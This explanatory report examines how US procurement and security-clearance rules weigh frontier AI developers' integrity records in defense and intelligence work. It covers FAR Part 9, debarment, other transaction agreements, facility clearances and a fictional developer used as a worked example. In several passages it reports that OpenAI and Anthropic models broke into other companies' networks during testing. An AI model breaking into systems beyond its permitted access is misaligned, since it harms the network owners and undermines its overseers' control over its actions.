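# Should an AI company's past misconduct bar it from national security work?

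## How AI companies come to do national security work

US defense and intelligence agencies buy AI from a small group of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each has an integrity record, meaning any history of convictions, judgments, settlements, investigations and compliance failures. Officials can review this record at several points before a company does military or intelligence work, and they have considerable discretion in weighing it. People disagree about how much it should count.

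The disagreement tends to arise when a regulator is investigating an AI developer but has not yet proved anything, while staff at the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) are testing that developer's model for a classified network. Officials could delay approval until the investigation ends, go ahead with extra safeguards, or treat the two matters as unrelated.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). By early August, technology companies were proposing ways to keep their federal contracts going (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). On August 31, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list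 of AI tools for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

### Three separate decisions

That approval settled only whether a product could run on a network. Other officials decide separately whether to buy from a company and whether to trust it with secrets.

Purchasing officials make the buying decision. For an ordinary contract, that official is a contracting officer, an employee with written authority to commit the government's money. The officer must first find the company fit to receive that particular award. This finding is called a responsibility determination in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing by contract. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office was behind the 2025 frontier AI deals. It became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after the president ordered agencies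 to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programs, solicitations and partnerships continue under the new name.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a separate part of the department, vets companies and decides whether to grant them a facility clearance, which allows access to classified information. Employees need their own clearances.

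Even if a company has a signed deal and a clearance, its model can't run on a government network until an authorizing official accepts the security risk of running that system on that network and issues an "authorization to operate". Cloud products usually also need a more general security approval through FedRAMP, the federal program for certifying cloud services, and through the department's own Impact Levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks.

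Anthropic went through all of these steps before its dispute with the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists them as undisputed facts. The counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, authorized Anthropic's Claude models for Level 4 and 5 work. A month later, the Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

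A company can agree to put its models on classified networks before they reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI portal. OpenAI won a $200 million award in June 2025 and made a classified-network agreement in February 2026, but ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only at the end of August 2026. xAI's Grok joined at the same time, and Google's Gemini was already there (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

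A developer can also reach government users without selling to the government. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). When a model arrives this way, purchasing officials deal with the contractor, so the developer's integrity record bears only indirectly on their decision.

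### Contracts and other transaction agreements

How closely purchasing officials must look at a company depends on the legal form of the deal. An ordinary contract is subject to the FAR, which binds a seller in ways that commercial customers seldom ask for. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of how the department buys AI, describes two of them. A contractor must generally keep working during a dispute with the government. Contracting staff also assess its performance at least once a year, in a database that later buyers consult when they choose between bidders or judge a company's fitness.

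Trope gives the example of Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel its part in Project Maven, a military program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google continued the contract but then declined to seek the follow-on work. The contract is not public, but if the Federal Acquisition Regulation governed it, stopping early would probably have put Google in breach and damaged its performance record.

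Other transaction agreements exist partly to attract companies put off by standard procurement rules. They are flexible agreements, often for prototypes, that lie outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The two sides negotiate any duties beyond those the authorizing statute requires, so the FAR's responsibility determination and annual performance reports do not apply by default. The statute also lets the department move from a successful prototype to a production deal without a new competition, if the first award was competitive. These agreements are attractive because they are fast, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that, while they cut red tape, they are also "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals".

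The department's notice, reproduced in the procurement database HigherGov, describes OpenAI's 2025 award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" with a value of $200 million. That figure is a ceiling. HigherGov's entry for the same agreement lists a potential value of just under $2 million and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The database may lag behind actual spending, but the gap is a reason not to treat the $200 million as money paid.

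The evidence is a little less direct for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes, on terms that share much of their wording. Other transaction agreements are usually used for prototypes, so the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI very probably took the same form as OpenAI's.

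The papers also show that OpenAI's work expanded in 2026 through an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The exact terms are disputed. One released version contains a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" from the model, but OpenAI and the department say that this version was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the clause. A government lawyer had first confirmed the document as final, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. Under either account, the deal was an amendment, which adds work to an existing agreement without a new choice of supplier and so gives nobody an obvious occasion to review the company's integrity record again.

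### The awards since 2025

On June 16, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Government, a program meant to bring its public-sector work together (OpenAI, 2025). Its agreement with the department came the same month. By mid-July the department had named all four developers (Albon, 2025). Each agreement had a $200 million ceiling.

Besides supplying software, the companies would advise the department on its AI strategy, run tabletop exercises with its staff and forecast the risks of their own future models, according to papers that The Intercept obtained. In return, they could receive sensitive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the forecasting in particular. She cited the break-ins during testing as a reason to doubt that the developers were fit to help build guardrails, and said companies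 had a conflict of interest in reporting on the risks of their own products. Her objection bears on integrity records generally, because a department that relies on a supplier for candid advice about its own product has more reason to care about the supplier's honesty than one buying trucks, which it can inspect for itself.

In January 2026 the department set out to buy AI faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, dated January 9, called for access to the newest models within 30 days of their public release and for shorter waits for authorizations to operate. According to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026), Hegseth also described a "barrier removal" team that could waive requirements not set by statute. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, encouraged companies to use other transaction agreements. Hegseth also instructed that any contract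 for AI services permit "any lawful use".

That last term split the four developers. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, and the department shut it out by designating it a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation under one of the two statutes involved, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The other three agreed to do classified work. A deal with xAI became public on February 23. OpenAI's followed on February 27, a few hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a deal was emerging, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's amended agreement allows its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. The government blacked out an entire section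 headed "System Oversight".

On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense announced agreements to deploy AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The final list in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* has eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined hours after the first seven, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Not all of them are frontier AI developers in the usual sense. NVIDIA chiefly designs chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services are better known for cloud computing.

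The exact nature of these deals is still not public. The Miami Herald reported that the department gave no prices, and that an official said some of the companies had active contracts while others had been announced on the basis of agreements, with formal contracts still to come. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on July 6 asking for the full terms and the criteria the department had used to choose the companies. She asked in particular about Reflection, which she said had yet to release a model publicly. It is also not known whether or how the officials who chose the companies considered their integrity records.

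Since May, most of the public news has been about deployment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also described military users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform, working with ChatGPT and Grok. Funding is growing too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the department's work with nine AI firms, chosen because each had a recent award from the Chief Digital and AI Office or a sizable stake in a company that did.

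The intelligence agencies are harder to follow because they publish much less about what they buy. The deputy director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models. The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing them, but the deputy director would not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. HigherGov lists one smaller deal in the related field of military cyber operations. In October 2025, OpenAI and US Cyber Command signed a one-year other transaction agreement, worth up to $3.5 million, for training on an AI platform.

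### What counts as misconduct

Arguments about whether these companies deserve such work often fail to distinguish between kinds of misconduct that should carry different weight. The most firmly established kind is a breach of law confirmed by a conviction, a court judgment or a regulator's final finding. A settlement is more ambiguous. The company pays money or accepts conditions to end a case, often without admitting anything, so the terms may be public while the facts remain in dispute. Compliance failures are violations of rules the company had to follow, such as a security requirement in a contract or a deadline for reporting an incident, and many never reach a court.

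Unproven allegations, such as complaints, pending lawsuits and open investigations, belong on an integrity record because officials may reasonably want to know about them. But officials learn much less from an investigation that ends without a finding than from a judgment, and a company with many users and enemies will collect more allegations than an obscure one.

Refusing the government's terms is not misconduct in any of these senses. Anthropic and the department disagreed about what a contract should permit, and a company is free to turn a contract down. Harm done by a model is also not necessarily misconduct by the company that built it. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would count as a breach of law or a compliance failure only if the company had violated a statute or other binding duty, for example by running the tests without safeguards that a contract required.

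## What contracting rules do with a company's record

Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) gives officials two ways to act on a company's integrity record. Before each award, a contracting officer must decide whether the company is fit to perform that contract. An agency official can also suspend or debar the company, which shuts it out of new contracts across the executive branch. Most of the offenses listed in Part 9 are forms of dishonesty, many of them toward the government as a customer, so the rules fit a company that has padded its invoices much better than one that has mishandled its users' data.

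### Which version of the rules applies

Part 9 is being rewritten. The original text dates to September 1983, according to Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), which compares the old and new wording. In 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the whole FAR, and the FAR Council, which maintains it, began posting replacement text part by part. Agencies adopt the new text through a class deviation, which lets them depart from the codified regulation for a whole category of purchases. Nearly all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

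Most contracting officers now use the rewritten Part 9, but it is still a deviation, not a final rule. The council formally proposed a new Part 9 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19, and gave no date for a final version. Wiley's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists two sets of proposed rules, with the last set expected before the end of 2026.

The deviation text leaves the integrity rules largely unchanged. Much of the editing in the debarment rules replaces "shall" with "must". The final version could differ more, because Wiley notes that some of the council's proposals go further than the deviations. The overhaul's stated purpose is faster buying. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), said when announcing the first set of proposals that federal purchasing "should not be measured by how well people navigate paperwork".

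### The finding before each award

The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, contains seven general standards for a responsible contractor. One of them, 9.104-1(d), is "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The other six concern money, delivery schedule, past performance, organization and skills, equipment, and legal eligibility.

Part 9 does not define "satisfactory". The standard lists no disqualifying offenses and sets no look-back period or dollar threshold. The rules on past performance are firmer. An officer must presume that a company with a recent deficiency in contract performance is not responsible, unless the cause was outside its control or it has taken corrective action. The rules contain no such presumption for a company that has recently broken the law.

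On paper, the burden is on the company to show that it is responsible. Without a clear indication that it is, the officer must find it nonresponsible. In practice, the officer works from a few standard sources, beginning with what the company discloses about itself.

For contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, a company fills in certification 52.209-5. It must disclose whether it or its senior people have, in the past three years, had a conviction or civil judgment for certain offenses, including fraud on a public contract, bid-related antitrust violations, theft, bribery, false statements and tax evasion. It must also disclose whether any of them currently face government charges for such an offense.

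Answering yes does not disqualify the company, but the officer must promptly request more information. If the answer reveals an indictment, charge, conviction, civil judgment or federal tax debt above $15,000, the officer must also notify the official who handles debarment before making the award. The officer may then proceed.

The rule for federal felonies is stricter. Every solicitation includes a representation, 52.209-11, that requires a corporation to disclose a recent federal felony conviction. If it has one, the officer can't make the award until a debarring official has considered excluding the company and decided that this is unnecessary. Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update* explains that the requirement comes from language Congress has put in spending laws since 2012 and covers convictions in the previous 24 months. This is the closest Part 9 comes to an automatic bar for a company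 with a criminal conviction.

A second disclosure, 52.209-7, applies to contracts expected to exceed $750,000. A company that already has a large amount of federal business must report certain legal proceedings from the past five years in a government database, the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS). FAPIIS also holds past performance reviews, terminations for default, earlier findings of nonresponsibility, and records of suspensions, debarments and administrative agreements.

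The officer must check FAPIIS before any award above the simplified acquisition threshold and consider everything there about the bidder. The check also covers the bidder's immediate owner, its subsidiaries, and any predecessor company that held a federal contract or grant in the last three years. When one company has absorbed another, as SpaceX did with xAI, the officer may have to weigh both companies' records. If the database lists a proceeding connected with a government contract, the officer must ask the company to explain and, where it seems warranted, refer the matter to the debarring official. The officer must document in the contract file how they took the database into account.

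Officers may also consult sources that Part 9 suggests, including colleagues in other contracting offices, other agencies, trade associations, the company's customers and suppliers, and publications. An officer who reads about a lawsuit in a newspaper may therefore ask about it, but officers don't have to search for such reports.

A contracting officer who signs a contract thereby finds the company responsible. The officer does not have to give reasons separately, although supporting documents belong in the file. Rejecting an otherwise winning bidder takes more work, because the officer must sign a determination that states the grounds. If the grounds are integrity or past performance and the contract is above the threshold, the officer must usually also post the determination in FAPIIS within three working days, and it generally becomes public after 14 days. The information that officers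 gather to reach a favorable finding mostly stays inside the government. An officer who is unsure about a company thus has an administrative reason to sign, apart from any pressure to buy quickly.

A rival bidder has little chance of overturning a finding that a company is responsible, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about contract awards, reviews such findings only in narrow circumstances. A finding of nonresponsibility applies to one contract. Federal courts have treated repeated refusals on the same integrity grounds as a "de facto debarment", which is unlawful unless the company gets the notice and chance to respond that a formal debarment requires.

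When a developer sells through another contractor, as Anthropic did through Palantir, that contractor must generally judge whether the developer is responsible. The contracting officer may judge a subcontractor directly when that is in the government's interest, for example when the need is urgent or subcontractors will do much of the work. Officers can use this power when a frontier model is part of another company's product, but they don't have to.

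### What the database leaves out

FAPIIS covers only a small part of a company's legal history. Companies must report proceedings only if they are connected with winning or performing a federal contract or grant. Part 9's definition of an administrative proceeding likewise includes state and federal cases only if they are connected with performing a federal contract or grant.

Most of the legal trouble that AI developers get into does not arise from government business. The database would not include a privacy regulator's fine over a consumer chatbot, a jury verdict for copying books to train a model, or a state's case over harm to children, even if a court had established every fact. But it could include a fairly small finding of overbilling on a federal research grant, because the grant is government business.

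Even cases about government business can go undisclosed. A company must disclose a settlement only if it acknowledged fault, and companies often settle to avoid doing so. Companies also don't have to disclose investigations that have not produced a result. When an officer posts information about a subcontractor's violation in FAPIIS, it goes on the main contractor's record, so a developer that sells to the military only through other companies may build up little record of its own.

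An entry's age and subject matter can also limit its relevance. Entries can cover a five-year period, and Part 9 cautions officers that some may be irrelevant to present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the company now. Its examples are an expired exclusion or administrative agreement, and information about contracts for completely different products or services. This advice concerns how much weight to give an entry, so an officer may still decide that an old debarment matters.

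Frontier AI developers are also new to national security work, so contracting officers have less of a record to review. Officers may not count a lack of performance history against a company or as proof that it is responsible. They therefore judge whether a new entrant meets the integrity standard mostly from the company's own certification and whatever they happen to know about it.

A narrow database has some advantages. It holds mostly official findings about conduct that contracting staff understand, and it spares them from judging the merits of a copyright suit. The drawback is that two officers can follow the rules and still treat the same developer differently. One may read about a child-safety case in the news, ask the developer about it and be unsatisfied with the answer, while another may check only FAPIIS, find nothing and sign the contract.

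### Grounds for suspension and debarment

A different official, the agency's suspending and debarring official, decides whether to exclude a company from government work altogether. If several agencies have an interest in a case, an interagency committee decides which one will lead. Under the codified rules in *Subpart 9.4* (2026), officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, "and not for purposes of punishment". They should therefore not exclude a company that they think behaved badly but poses no continuing risk, though they may exclude one whose wrongdoing was modest if its controls are still poor.

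The causes for debarment fall into three groups. The first covers convictions and civil judgments for particular offenses, mostly the same ones listed on the certification form. It also covers those for any other offense that shows "a lack of business integrity or business honesty" and seriously and directly affects a contractor's present responsibility.

The second group covers conduct that an official can establish from the evidence without a court case, including serious breaches of a government contract and overdue federal taxes. Under this group, an agency may also debar a company if one of its principals knowingly failed to tell the government in time about credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation, a significant overpayment, or certain federal crimes, such as fraud and bribery, in connection with a contract. The duty to report lasts until three years after the final payment.

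The third is a catch-all, 9.406-2(c), which allows debarment on any other ground serious enough to affect the company's present responsibility. In principle, an official could use it for a developer's privacy violations or for reckless testing of a dangerous model. The official would have to show that the conduct happened and explain why it bears on whether the government can trust the company today. This clause is the main way the debarment rules can reach misconduct outside government contracts, most of which they do not name.

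#### How settlements and deferred prosecutions count

Whether a case that ended in a deal belongs in the first group depends on how the rules define a "conviction." The term covers guilty verdicts, guilty pleas and pleas of no contest. It also covers outcomes that are the functional equivalent of a court judgment establishing a crime, including deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors file charges but hold off pursuing them while the company meets certain conditions. A deal made without the court's participation counts only if the company admits guilt, so a company that signs a non-prosecution agreement out of court and admits nothing has no conviction for this purpose, even if it paid a large penalty.

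A "civil judgment" is a court's disposition of a civil action, expressly including settlements, stipulations and any other disposition "that creates a civil liability for the complained of wrongful acts". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase also limits which settlements count. If it does, a settlement that leaves liability unresolved would not qualify; otherwise, any settlement that a judge approves would. A private agreement after which the two sides drop the case is the hardest to fit under either reading, because the court has decided little or nothing.

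Even if a settlement does not count as a judgment under these definitions, the official can still look at the underlying conduct and rely on another cause, such as the catch-all, but must then prove what happened.

#### Standards of proof

To debar a company without a conviction or civil judgment, the official must establish the cause by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence". Officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether the important allegations are corroborated, and what they can reasonably infer. An indictment is enough by itself, and so are official findings by federal, state or local bodies. An open investigation is not enough by itself, but documents or testimony from it might be.

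Suspension is temporary. The agency must end it after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, unless prosecutors ask for a further six months. It can last beyond 18 months only if proceedings have begun by then. To suspend a company, the official must also conclude that immediate action is necessary, and the rules give officials wide discretion in judging this.

A company has 30 days to submit information and argument against a proposed debarment or a suspension, but a suspension has already taken effect when the 30 days begin. If the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, it can usually appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. There are exceptions for cases that rest on a conviction, judgment or indictment, and for suspensions where a hearing would harm a related prosecution.

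A proposed debarment works much like a suspension, making a company ineligible for new contracts as soon as the agency issues the notice. A proposed debarment does not have this immediate effect in the parallel system for grants and other assistance, and critics have questioned the difference. The FAR Council kept the immediate exclusion when it revised the rules in January 2025. According to Mondaq, the council did not think agencies overused the measure, particularly now that an official can first raise concerns in a "pre-notice letter" without excluding the company.

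#### The 17 factors

Even after finding a cause for debarment, the official should weigh 17 factors before deciding whether to debar the company. Ten of them concern the company's controls or its response to the misconduct. These include whether it had effective internal controls at the time, reported the problem promptly, investigated, cooperated, paid what it owed, disciplined those responsible and set up new procedures. They also include whether its managers understand how serious the misconduct was and whether it has had enough time to fix the causes.

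Six more factors concern how serious the misconduct was and the company's history. The official considers any pattern of earlier wrongdoing, the harm done, who took part and how senior they were, how widespread the conduct was, whether the leadership tolerated it, and whether other agencies or states have excluded the company or made agreements with it over similar conduct. The final factor is anything else appropriate to the case.

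The official does not score the factors on this list, and no single factor is decisive. But once a cause for debarment exists, the company must convince the official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The rules favor a company that corrected its problems early over one that disputed everything. For a suspension, the official may consider the same factors but does not have to.

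Many cases can end with an administrative agreement, in which the company accepts conditions such as monitoring and the agency doesn't exclude it. The official should post the agreement in FAPIIS within three working days. A company can also agree in a settlement to a voluntary exclusion, which keeps it out of government contracting for a fixed period.

### What an exclusion does, and how an agency can get around it

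Debarment should match the seriousness of the cause and generally should not exceed three years, and the agency should take any earlier suspension into account. Debarment for violating drug-free workplace rules can last five years, and debarment for a false certification about arms control treaties must last at least two. An agency can extend a debarment to protect the government, but not solely because of the facts that led to it. It can also shorten one, for instance after a genuine change of ownership or management. Under these limits, Subpart 9.4 does not allow a permanent ban on a developer for a single past episode.

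An exclusion covers all of a company's divisions unless the official limits it to certain divisions or products. The official may extend it to an affiliate, meaning a company under common control, only by naming the affiliate, giving it written notice and letting it respond. Evidence of control includes shared owners, managers, staff or facilities, or a new business formed after a debarment with much the same leadership. If a developer moved its government work to a sister company, the official could therefore exclude that company too. Officials may also attribute an executive's or employee's misconduct to the company if it happened on the job, or if the company knew of it or approved.

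Excluded companies appear in the System for Award Management, the government's register of contractors. Contracting officers must check its exclusion records after bids arrive and again immediately before award.

Agencies may continue a debarred company's existing contracts unless the head of the agency decides otherwise. They may not extend the contracts, exercise options or add new work without a written justification, and for some open-ended contracts they may order no more than the guaranteed minimum. If the Department of Defense debarred a developer whose model was already in use under an ordinary contract, the model could stay in use until that contract ran out.

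A contractor generally may not give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, which it must report to the contracting officer beforehand. However, this rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items. An excluded developer might therefore still be able to sell a contractor its standard AI model on the same terms it offers other businesses, but probably not a version modified for classified military use.

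The most important exception lets an agency do business with an excluded company if the agency's head, or in most cases someone the head designates, states in writing that there is a "compelling reason". The exception applies only to that agency's dealings, so everyone else must still treat the company as excluded.

*Subpart 9.4* does not define "compelling reason." The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR has long given examples, including the absence of any other supplier, urgency, and the needs of national defense. All of these could plausibly apply to a frontier model that military staff already depend on. The requirement still has some force because a senior official must put their name to the decision. But an agency head can override even the most severe contracting sanction by citing military need. The rule does not require the agency to look for a substitute first, or to add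 safeguards while it keeps buying.

### A worked example

Suppose that Larkfield, a fictional frontier AI developer, bids for a $30 million ordinary contract with the Department of Defense. Four things are on its record:

- It paid a group of authors to end a copyright suit over its training data. It admitted nothing, and the two sides dropped the case.
- A state attorney general alleged that Larkfield had misled parents about protections for children in its chatbot. The company agreed to a penalty and product changes without admitting fault, and a state court entered the agreement as a judgment.
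- Federal prosecutors are investigating whether its executives lied to investors about a security breach. They have charged nobody.
- On an earlier contract with a civilian agency, its finance chief found in January that Larkfield had overbilled by $400,000. The company told the agency in September and repaid the money.

| Item | On the certification form? | In FAPIIS? | Cause for exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
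| Copyright settlement | No | No | Only through the catch-all |
| State consumer-protection settlement | Only if the judgment is for a listed offense, such as false statements | No | Arguably, as a civil judgment; otherwise the catch-all |
| Open criminal inquiry | No, unless charges follow | No | Suspension only, if there is adequate evidence of the conduct |
| Late disclosure | No | Only if a performance review mentions it or a reportable proceeding follows | Yes, if a principal knowingly delayed |

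The copyright settlement is probably the best known of the four, and it has the least effect. The contracting officer may ask about it and consider it when judging Larkfield's business ethics, but can't treat it as an admission or a judgment. A debarring official would also have trouble using it. Copyright infringement is not among the listed offenses, and the nearest item in the rules, a violation of section 337 of the Tariff Act, concerns unfair practices in imports. The official would have to rely on the catch-all, which would mean proving what Larkfield did with the authors' work and showing why it affects the company's reliability now.

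Whether Larkfield must disclose the state case depends on the judgment's wording. If the judgment was for making false statements, Larkfield must disclose it on the certification, and the contracting officer must then request more information and notify the debarring official. If it refers only to unfair or deceptive trade practices, the company's lawyers will probably conclude that it need not disclose anything, though the officer may still learn about the case from the press. For a debarring official, the state case is more likely to count as a "civil judgment" than the copyright deal because a court was involved, but it is still doubtful whether a settlement without an admission qualifies.

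During the criminal inquiry, officials can do little unless they have evidence of their own. The contracting officer may ask Larkfield about the inquiry and take the answer into account, and the debarring official may send a pre-notice letter, but neither can treat the existence of the investigation as proof. An indictment for false statements would give the debarring official enough evidence to suspend Larkfield, though suspension would be optional. Larkfield would also have to report the charge on its next certification, and the contracting officer would have to refer it to the debarring official.

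The late disclosure is legally the most dangerous item for Larkfield, because a knowing failure to report a significant overpayment in time is a listed cause and requires no court case. The dispute would be over whether eight months was too long, whether $400,000 was significant, and whether the finance chief understood that the company owed the money. The Defense Department officer might never hear about this if the civilian agency left it out of its performance review. If the officer did find out, the rules would allow, but not require, a refusal on integrity grounds.

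None of the four items requires the officer to reject the bid. But if they leave the officer without a clear indication that Larkfield is responsible, the officer can't sign the contract. Otherwise the officer may sign, which counts as finding the company responsible, or refuse and explain why. The officer can't debar Larkfield from other contracts.

If a debarring official proposed debarment over the late disclosure, Larkfield would immediately become ineligible for new contracts and have 30 days to respond. The official may also weigh the other settlements, even though they would not have been grounds for debarment by themselves, because one of the 17 factors is any pattern or history of wrongdoing. Larkfield could point to the repayment, new billing controls and discipline for those responsible. An administrative agreement would be a plausible outcome. If the official debarred the company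 instead, the exclusion would normally last no more than three years, and the Secretary of Defense could still buy from Larkfield by giving a compelling reason in writing.

### Other transaction agreements

If Larkfield's $30 million deal were a prototype other transaction agreement, like the one OpenAI signed in 2025, the officials could lawfully skip almost all of these steps. In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025), the FAR councils responded to a request to explain how the suspension and debarment rules apply to other transaction agreements. They replied that the request was outside the scope of the revision, and that the FAR covers neither these agreements nor grants.

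The official who signs such an agreement therefore has no FAR duty to find that the company has a satisfactory record of integrity, to collect the certifications or to check FAPIIS. The statute behind the department's prototype agreements, 10 U.S.C. 4022, limits who may take part, sets rules on competition and requires senior approval of the largest deals, but it has no general test of a company's integrity. Defense guidance leaves much to the agreements officer's business judgment. Officers may run the same checks voluntarily and negotiate for disclosure of new investigations, and a cautious officer probably would.

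A formal exclusion from contracts probably also applies to other transaction agreements. Under *Subpart 9.4*, a debarment from contracts also has effect in the government-wide system that covers grants and other nonprocurement transactions. The rule for that system, 2 CFR part 180, defines a nonprocurement transaction as almost any transaction that is not a procurement contract. Read literally, this includes other transaction agreements, although the FAR's examples omit them. The system separately allows agency heads to grant exceptions. A debarred developer would thus probably need special permission for a prototype deal, while a developer with a long record of settlements but no debarment would not.

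After a successful prototype, the department may move to production through either a second "other transaction" agreement or an ordinary contract. The FAR test applies to an ordinary contract, so the officer must make a responsibility determination before signing. If the department uses a second "other transaction" agreement instead, the developer could go from a trial to wide military use without any official having to decide whether its record of integrity is satisfactory.

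## What the rules on classified access do with a company's record

A developer with a prototype agreement can avoid the purchasing rules' integrity test, but it can't avoid the clearance rules if its staff need access to classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that handle such information, defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires access to it. Officials deciding on a facility clearance must consider the company's past conduct.

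### Who can ask for a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under section 117.9 of the rulebook, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it needs a sponsor, either a government agency with classified work to give out or a cleared contractor that wants to bring the company in. The sponsor can make the request whenever the company needs access, including during bidding. Agencies usually try to keep classified information out of the bidding so that only the winner has to go through the process, according to the notice that introduced the rule, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

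The request goes to one of five security authorities: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the vetting. It acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The other authorities generally accept its decisions without repeating the vetting. Access to intelligence sources and methods needs further permission, which the intelligence director's office controls.

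An agency may sign a classified contract before the company has its clearance, but it can't share classified information until the clearance is granted. If the work is urgent, the security authority may grant an interim clearance while it finishes its inquiries. It may also grant a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if the sponsoring agency shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

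A company needs a sponsor to get a clearance, so every clearance begins with a customer who already wants to hire the company. Clearances also stay fairly private, because a company may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion.

### What the company must show

Most of the eligibility conditions are unrelated to misconduct. The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories. It must have enough cleared staff to run a security program, and it must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that a clearance would harm the national interest.

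Three conditions do concern conduct or trust:

- The company must have "a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings".
- Its senior management official, its security officer and the official who runs its insider threat program must hold personal clearances, and none of them may be excluded from government contracts.
- The company must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security interests, in the security authority's judgment.

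All three conditions apply to a company that wants to keep a clearance as well as to one seeking its first. The integrity condition, like the "satisfactory record" that contracting officers look for, names no offenses and has no time limit, so an official could count a ten-year-old antitrust judgment or decide it no longer matters. The condition covers "business dealings" in general, which clearly includes a privacy fine or a consumer-protection judgment, whereas the federal contractor database is mostly limited to proceedings connected with government awards.

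The third condition is broader still, because an official can decide that a company poses an unacceptable risk even if it has never broken a law. An agency with doubts about a developer could refuse it access on that ground without deciding whether its record was good enough.

### How officials apply the integrity condition

The most detailed public account of the process is a manual for government staff. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprints the Defense Department's version word for word and adds instructions for the Air Force and Space Force.

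The sponsor must pass on anything it knows that might affect the company's eligibility, or state that it knows of nothing. DCSA then checks whether the company or any of its key managers is on the government's list of excluded contractors. If so, DCSA consults the sponsor and the agency that imposed the exclusion, and decides whether to continue, continue with conditions or stop.

Unlike contracting officers, DCSA must also search public and government sources to check what the company has told it and to find other relevant information. The people vetting the developer for a clearance should therefore learn of a jury verdict over training data.

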